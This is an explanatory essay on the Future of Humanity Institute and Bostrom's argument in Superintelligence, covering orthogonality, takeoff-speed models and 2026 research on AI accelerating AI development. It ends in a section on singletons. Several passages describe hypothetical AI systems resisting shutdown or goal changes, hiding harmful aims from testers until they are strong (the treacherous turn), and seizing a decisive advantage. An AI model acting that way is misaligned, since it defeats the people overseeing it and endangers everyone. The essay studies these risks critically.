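# How the Future of Humanity Institute and the book Superintelligence framed AI risk

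## The institute, the book and the argument in outline

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that worked from 2005 to 2024 on large questions about the future of civilisation. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became the standard statement of the case that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system existed when he wrote, and he did not claim to know when one would. He argued that building one could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that people should work on preventing this before one was built.

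### From human enhancement to AI

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who became a futurist and then a philanthropist, funded Bostrom's institute. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, learned through a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Bostrom and Martin also sat side by side at a donors' dinner, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts Martin's funding for FHI, including extensions, at £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012.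 Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, warns that his history is not unbiased.

In its early years, the institute worked mainly on subjects other than AI. Its first major project, the EU-funded ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities beyond their natural range. The Oxford team handled the part on cognitive abilities. Bostrom cared about the topic, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but the institute also chose research partly for the funding. Sandberg recalls that it had three salaried researchers besides the director and sometimes took on less relevant research just to pay the bills.

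FHI also did a smaller amount of work on catastrophic risk. Bostrom had set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, before FHI existed. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other dangers, and FHI held a conference on the same theme. AI was one danger among several in both, with a chapter in the book and a place on the conference programme.

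The change came from a book on existential risk. By Sandberg's account, Bostrom began it in 2009 and soon found the chapter on AI growing much larger than planned, because the problem of self-improving machines was deeper and wider than he had expected. The chapter became a research project and then the whole book. Ough dates the start of the writing to the early 2010s, when interest in AI was reviving. Meanwhile FHI was winding down its enhancement work, since the likely effects of enhancement over the coming years looked minor compared with those of AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI and circulated an early manuscript among the participants. It hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and a study group discussed the work in progress.

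### The argument as a chain

Bostrom opens the book with a fable, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them. One fretful bird objects that they should first learn to tame owls. The others go looking for an egg anyway, and Bostrom leaves the story without an ending. The book argues that AI developers could make the same mistake by building a superintelligent AI before learning to control it.

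Bostrom never sets that argument out formally. The philosophers John Danaher and Gregor Betz have each reconstructed it from his chapters, Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) and Betz in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a map of the book's premises and conclusions. In the outline below, the speed of growth is a separate step.

1. Superintelligence is possible. Several technical routes lead past the human level, among them AI, the copying of a human brain in software, and genetic enhancement. Bostrom thinks AI the most plausible.
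2. Intelligence and goals are independent. A very capable machine could have almost any final goal, including one in which human welfare has no part.
3. Most goals imply seeking power. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running and gathers resources. People depend on many of the same resources, and human bodies consist of usable atoms.
4. Growth could be fast. Once machines do the work of improving machines, the passage from human level to superintelligence might take days or months instead of decades.
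5. One system could dominate. The first project to get there might pull so far ahead that nobody could oppose it.
6. A machine with harmful goals could hide them until then, so that tests beforehand would reveal nothing wrong.
7. Therefore the default outcome may be existential catastrophe.

"Default" here means what happens if nobody has solved the problem of control. Betz hedges the conclusion twice, calling catastrophe a *plausible* default outcome of explosive growth in machine intelligence, and that growth a serious *possibility*. The hedges matter because the argument depends on every step. If a clever machine were bound to be benevolent, its power would be no threat. If growth were slow and many systems stayed about equally capable, people would have time to notice a bad one and allies to help restrain it. If five of the steps are uncertain, independent of one another and each 80 per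 cent likely to hold, the chance that the whole argument holds is about one in three.

Bostrom answers that a one-in-three chance would be plenty. He writes that the prospect deserves the utmost seriousness even at a "moderately small probability". The chain of argument is much stronger as a case for paying attention than as a prediction, and much of the dispute over the book comes from readers who took it as a prediction.

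### Goals, power and concealment

Bostrom calls the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, an article whose title he reused for a chapter of the book, Bostrom (2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents a possible agent. One of his examples is a machine of any level of intelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thinks this sounds absurd because people expect machines to have the motives of evolved creatures, such as a concern for food, safety or reputation, but a designed mind need not have any of them.

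Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. A philosopher may reply that a fully rational being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing is wrong. Bostrom can accept this, because a machine might lack whatever faculty a being needs to grasp moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but the man could still plan superbly. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

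Ben Goertzel, who works on building general-purpose AI, objects to the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) is prepared to accept it "in principle" but asks why anyone should care, since thermodynamics also permits, in principle, your head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken. He thinks the important question is which goals real machines will have, and people will design and teach those machines, not draw them at random from the space of possible minds. This is a good objection to anyone who treats orthogonality as a forecast. It is weaker against Bostrom's main use of the thesis, which is to remove the assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. To argue from there that AI is dangerous, Bostrom also needs the claim that human values are hard to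 build into a machine. He makes it in the same article, where he says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

Bostrom argues that some of a machine's conduct can be predicted even if its final goal could be anything, because some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals would all pursue them. He calls this thesis instrumental convergence. His most famous example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Even without malice or a built-in wish to survive, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. It would also have a reason to improve its technology and acquire more metal, energy and land, until it was using the Earth itself as raw material. The reasoning would be almost the same if the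 machine's goal were to calculate the decimal places of pi.

Bostrom qualifies this claim too. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance by adopting promise-keeping as a goal and letting others verify it so that they will trust it in a bargain. Goertzel asks whether the "wide range" of goals that Bostrom says these means serve is 90 per cent of all goals or 0.01 per cent, and nobody knows enough to say. This complaint is correct, and Bostrom's article offers only examples in answer to it. Goertzel also suspects that in a struggle among powerful machines, those free to build successors quite unlike themselves would defeat those that kept a fixed goal. If he is right, different machines would end up with the power, but people would still have no obvious protection from them.

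Builders would presumably test a machine before they trusted it. Bostrom doubts that tests are enough because of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way its builders intended, so it gives helpful answers, is delightful company and makes money. Each improvement brings better results until the AI is intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. It goes ahead if nobody can stop it, and otherwise hides the idea and keeps behaving as before.

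The AI in this story need not deceive anyone. Its good behaviour is genuine until it thinks of the electrodes, and no test could expose a plan that does not yet exist. If an AI does conceal aims it already has, passing a test may be only weak evidence that it is safe. The odds that it is deceptive after it passes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a deceptive AI would pass to the chance that a safe one would. If both would almost certainly pass, the ratio is close to one and the designers learn almost nothing from the test.

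Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, sees a serious problem with this argument. It seems to imply that no amount of good behaviour could rule out a later turn, and even that a dangerous AI might already exist and be biding its time. He suspects that Bostrom would treat a long record of harmless conduct as some evidence of safety, but he cannot find that qualification in the chapter. Goertzel suggests experiments on weaker systems to learn under what conditions an AI turns on its makers. These would be useful if the tendency to deceive appears before the skill to do it well. Bostrom worries that the early trend may mislead engineers. For a long time smarter machines are safer, so engineers conclude that more intelligence makes a machine safer, but past some point the relation reverses.

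### What Bostrom took over and what he added

Little of this was new in 2014. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as the machine was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Good had thus already described the control problem. Bostrom quotes the passage in his first chapter and is astonished that the founders of AI, who expected human-level machines soon, mostly gave no thought to what would come next or whether it was safe. Vernor Vinge had also quoted Good in his 1993 essay on the singularity. Bostrom kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had gathered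 too many techno-utopian associations.

The closest forerunner was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who led the founding of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. He and Bostrom had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, and often corresponded. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superhuman AI but grew alarmed. He wrote the AI chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which he warned against concluding too early that one understands the subject. Goertzel judged that all the big ideas in *Superintelligence* had appeared first in Yudkowsky's writing. The idea of convergent goals also owed much to Stephen Omohundro, whose two 2008 papers on the "basic drives" of AI systems Bostrom calls pioneering. Olle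 Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, names the theory after both men.

Goertzel had his own disagreements with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but Raffi Khatchadourian (2015), a more neutral observer, shared his view of the book's originality. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian wrote that the book was not meant as "a treatise of deep originality". He thought its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life.

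Yudkowsky had spread his case over some fifteen years of mailing lists, blog posts and essays. Bostrom put the claims in order, so that readers could see which depended on which and attack one without taking on the rest. He also gave readers terms for them. Besides those above, there is the "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world, and the "singleton", a world with a single top-level decision-maker. Oxford University Press published the book, which was by an Oxford professor and written in a tone that established institutions could take seriously. Miles Brundage observed in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that the topic had until then been covered mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists, and he found Bostrom's book clearer and more rigorous than any of them.

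Goertzel thought that Bostrom had presented the argument more soberly than anyone at Yudkowsky's institute but had not improved it. This is perhaps too harsh, since a well-ordered argument is easier to criticize, and Goertzel himself made his objections by going through Bostrom's formulations premise by premise.

### Setting an agenda

In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wanted the book to draw attention to the question and to show people specific research projects they could take up. Setting an agenda in this sense means deciding which questions other people treat as important, which a person can do even while being wrong about the answers.

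In his review, Brundage thought that Bostrom had demolished what the book calls the null hypothesis, the view that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously yet, but had hardly settled whether machine intelligence would grow explosively. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who was arguing about the same question but rejected Bostrom's answer, because he could not see how one project would improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

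The wording of a question can also favour one answer. Bostrom's eighth chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel complains that it supports only the weaker claim that doom is a plausible outcome. The book has no companion chapter asking whether the default might be utopia. The title shifts the burden of proof. Someone who assumes doom by default will want to know why a particular machine would be safe before anyone switches it on, instead of waiting for evidence of harm as someone who assumes safety would.

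## How fast machine intelligence would grow

Bostrom devotes a chapter of the book to the claim that growth could be fast. He calls the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The length determines how much people could do in response. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and engineers could try one safety method after another. Over months, both would have to improvise. A takeoff of a few days might be over before most people had heard of it, so only preparations made beforehand would help.

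None of this depends on when the takeoff starts. Someone can believe human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's model is a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows is dI/dt = O/R, where O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A laboratory that hires a second team as good as its first doubles the effort, but if the first team has already made the easy improvements, recalcitrance has gone up and each team achieves less for the same effort.

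The effort to improve the system comes from the project's staff, from the outside world (for instance through better chips and published research), and from the system itself. A weak system contributes little. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, the system is the main source of its own improvement, and each improvement increases what it can contribute.

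Bostrom could not exclude a slow takeoff, but he thought it less likely than either a moderate or a fast one because he expected optimization power to rise a great deal while recalcitrance stayed low or fell. Optimization power would rise before the crossover because a system close to human level would attract money and talent, and after it because the system would do more and more of the work. He had several arguments for low recalcitrance. If programmers lacked one key insight for a long time, their system might leap from below human level to far above it once they found it. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb much of what people have written. If hardware was plentiful by then, developers could run the system faster or in many copies. Bostrom also borrowed Yudkowsky's idea that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein looks huge to people but is small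 next to the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. A steadily improving machine might therefore cross the whole human range in a short time.

The key-insight argument, that a single discovery could take AI from well below human level to well above it, has held up worst. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is grossly implausible because AI had made slow but steady progress for sixty years and human intelligence has a great many parts. The record since 2014 supports the criticism. AI capabilities have risen along with computing power and a long series of improvements to algorithms, and no single discovery has produced such a jump.

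### A worked example

The equation gives a prediction only with an assumption about how recalcitrance behaves. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Let I start at 1, and let k, which sets the timescale, be one year. The table gives the results for three assumptions about recalcitrance, with t in years.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 1 to 100 |
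|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k) | I = e^t | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Falls as intelligence rises (k/I) | I = 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 years | 0.99 years |
| Rises with intelligence (kI) | I = 1 + t | 9 years | 99 years |

If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = I, and intelligence grows exponentially, like compound interest. If recalcitrance falls, dI/dt = I². The first tenfold gain then takes almost eleven months and the next takes about one month. At the end of the year the formula gives infinity, so it clearly no longer describes any real machine. If recalcitrance rises, the system's extra ability only just offsets the extra difficulty, so dI/dt = 1 and intelligence grows by one unit a year.

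Intermediate cases are also possible. If recalcitrance is k·I^a, growth is faster than under constant recalcitrance when a is below zero and slower when a is above zero. At a = 0.5, going from 1 to 100 takes 18 years. If k were a week instead of a year, constant recalcitrance would give the hundredfold gain in under five weeks. The same equation is thus consistent with a takeoff of days or decades, depending on two quantities that Bostrom argued about but did not measure.

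One early reader, in the online reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, wanted some quantitative sense of how far optimization power would grow and where the crossover lay. The reader pointed out that the effort going into projects of all kinds increases all the time without any of them taking over the world. The reader found Bostrom's case for his conclusion insufficient but left open whether the conclusion was false.

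Intelligence also has no known natural scale, and the choice of scale changes the shape of the growth curve. Growth that is exponential on one scale becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The later models therefore replace I with measurable quantities, such as the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

### What experts expected

One piece of evidence about the length of the takeoff was a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The median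 respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

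The sample leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence gave 72 of the 170 replies. Their response rate was 65 per cent, compared with 29 per cent among the most cited authors and 10 per cent in the Greek association. Even so, the answers give little support to a takeoff lasting days. Most respondents expected superintelligence to follow within a generation, which fits either a moderate or a slow takeoff. Bostrom's ranking of the three speeds was therefore bolder than his respondents' opinion, though neither he nor they had seen a takeoff.

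### Three objections

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating this on a shared blog in 2008, six years before the book came out, and they and their colleagues later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's main argument was that most progress consists of many small innovations by many people, who copy, sell and combine them. A machine improving itself in isolation would have to outpace all of them at once. He imagined a company, UberTool, that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon lead every industry, and asked whether a sensible investor would invest in it. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's work was brilliant and influential, but his laboratory never pulled ahead of the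 rest of the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not improve his brain, so human thought remained the slowest part of the loop, whereas an AI could work on the thinking itself. He also pointed to human evolution, where a modest change in brains produced a species far more powerful than chimpanzees. Judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry, Hanson thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months, but he doubted that such growth would happen inside one project. The worked example can't settle that question because it treats the system as if it were alone.

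Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a different case in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that many people are trying to build useful AI, and that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore have a somewhat less capable system, already changing the economy, before anyone has an extremely capable one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. Most of it would count as moderate in Bostrom's terms.

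The obvious objection to Christiano is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, where a small biological difference seems to have made an enormous practical one. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness at every stage and would be unlikely to overlook an easy change that made their systems far more useful. His argument is weakest for abilities that are of little use until the last part is in place, and nobody knows how many such abilities there are.

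The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that physical resources limit any machine. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and the table's 99 years is closer to the truth than its 0.99 years.

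The point about chess is fairly weak because the usual measure of chess strength is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten, so a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. The point about ideas is much stronger, but it does not settle the question, because human researchers multiply slowly while AI researchers could multiply as fast as efficiency improved. Chips kept getting better for decades despite the growing difficulty because the industry kept adding people. Thorstad showed that Bostrom had not justified his conclusion. The conclusion could still be true if research effort grew fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and later researchers tried to measure how the two compare.

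### Fast growth without a jump

Bostrom's arguments for a short takeoff mix discontinuity with fast growth, which later writers distinguished. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well above the earlier trend, and fast growth need not contain one. In the worked example with falling recalcitrance, capability grows a hundredfold in a year along a curve that is smooth everywhere. A system could also jump well above the trend after a lucky discovery and then improve slowly for decades.

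The missing key insight and the stock of unused hardware are reasons to expect a jump, while the feedback from a system working on itself is a reason to expect fast growth. The distinction matters in practice because people tracking smooth growth can see it speed up, whereas a jump would come without warning. Christiano accepted fast growth but rejected the jump, and most of the detailed modelling since 2018 also describes fast growth without a jump.

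### Models with measurable parts

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early model of this kind. Davidson replaces intelligence with the share of cognitive work that AI can do, so the crossover becomes a gradual shift of work from people to machines. He assumes that this share depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, which is how he measured the takeoff.

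In 2025 the research organisation Forethought narrowed the question to software, because new chip factories take years to build. Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether AI could cause an explosion by improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Their analysis depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling in efficiency comes sooner than the last, and slows down when r is below 1. These cases correspond to falling and rising recalcitrance in the table. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten.

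The most serious objection is that AI researchers learn by training models, which requires chips. Without enough chips for their experiments, a million automated scientists might be little better than a thousand. The evidence on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments is inconclusive. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also considers an intelligence explosion driven by software. It sets out milestones from a superhuman coder through a superhuman AI researcher to systems beyond that, and expects this vast improvement to take months to years. *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledges relying on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. Like Davidson's three years, this is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

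Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the race between effort and difficulty into a condition that one can check. They ask when AI could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, and find that a product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
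- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research had both roughly tripled each year. They base the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. On past data, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, which makes the third quantity about 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

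To estimate how close the world was to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported being four times as productive with the company's Claude models. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers had probably overestimated their gain. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have raised productivity by more.

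Their paper also corrects Good's view that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Full automation is not enough if ideas quickly get harder to find or if some other input runs short. They also expect growth spurts. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once.

Tadepalli (2026) identifies a further weakness in the book's equation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Bostrom weights effort by quality, which suggests that enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock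 of chips can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the automated workforce does not grow. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent intervals that both reach below 1. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. The rate at which efficiency improves accounted for nearly half of the uncertainty. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. He leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could lower the odds of an explosion. Twelve years after the book, the best estimate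 of what Bostrom called recalcitrance is almost exactly at the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down.

### AI research in 2026

By late 2026 researchers could look for evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. The evaluation group METR sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that this estimate drew on scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for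 perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far for the part of Bostrom's model that sceptics doubted most, that AI would come to supply a substantial part of the effort to improve AI. It does not show that the crossover has happened, which would mean AI supplying more than half of the total. If contributions simply added up, AI would supply about 0.7 of a total pace of 1.9, or a little under two-fifths. That sum is only a rough guide to how far off the crossover is, because people and AI systems work on the same projects and make each other more useful.

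The estimate has weak points. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4 times, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of METR's main conclusions was that it observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad's argument, though a year of fast progress is a short time in which to reach a limit.

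Forecasters had thought this sort of acceleration possible but unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the forecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent, while the experts barely changed theirs. These forecasts look low, but they have not failed, because doubling the pace at one company is different from tripling it across the whole field.

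#### Choosing experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, it matters a great deal whether AI can choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI system, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The researchers had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. They compared the computing time each needed to reach the same score, so a model that needed half the expert's computing time got a multiplier of 2.

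The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding chips, so the result weakens the objection that a fixed stock of chips must stop an intelligence explosion. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues and found that a fully automated laboratory could sustain its own acceleration over most of the plausible range. A laboratory that still spent a third of its money on human researchers could do so only under favourable assumptions.

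Other results in the same study point the other way. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of the time they took, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no acceleration. Models had become much quicker at matching experts, but their lead in final quality grew at the same pace as before. The researchers also classified 540 submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions. With 40 hours of computing time, competently recombining known components may be the best way to win.

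The test also did not cover the choice of which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE* by asking models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, which obscures such differences. A system can be above the human level at one part of research and below it at another, which makes it hard to say when the takeoff began.

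#### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more than anyone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The largest single reason for the change was METR's report. They calculated that it implied AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical one. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent.

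If Lifland and colleagues are right, the step from superhuman researchers to systems better than experts at nearly everything would take months, which is the moderate takeoff that Bostrom considered likely. Several of their other methods, including extrapolations of staff surveys and of automation levels inside Anthropic, also pointed to 2027 or 2028. These methods agree partly because they use data from the same company over the same few months. One report moved the forecast by years, which also shows how loosely constrained the earlier model was, and they say they have not worked out why it went wrong.

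Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. A naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, would reach superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the feedback is strong enough to compound, and Tadepalli's estimates are evenly split on whether it is.

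A takeoff on this timetable would be hard to reconcile with Christiano's gradual path, in which world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. No such boom has begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms over three years. AI capabilities have risen without a large jump, as Christiano expected, but they could become superhuman before their effects appear in economic output.

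#### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute what the measurements capture. Most tests of AI research use tasks that a computer can grade, and the three researchers see a large and growing gap between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers still take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

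On four of the tasks in *TasteVal*, the researchers hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of the level of ability. The results give less support to their view of the trend, because the newer model, Opus 5.0, still scored more than nine times as high as the older Opus 4.5, a gap at least as wide as on the ordinary version. This evidence is limited, since it covers only two models and four tasks, and much real research has no score at all, even a hidden one. But nothing here suggests that progress on messier problems has stalled.

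Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI transforms society. A new drug still needs clinical trials however quickly a machine designs it. This argument doesn't affect Bostrom's equation, which describes the growth of intelligence inside the machine. It weakens his account of what a short takeoff would do to the world, unless the machine could achieve its goals without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

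## Whether one system or project would dominate

The length of a takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. If several projects improve their systems side by side over decades, none is likely to get far ahead. If one project goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, it will probably finish before any rival starts. In the book, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have one. If the project lost control, the machine would have the advantage instead. Either could use it to form what he calls a singleton.

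### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation and who gets which land.

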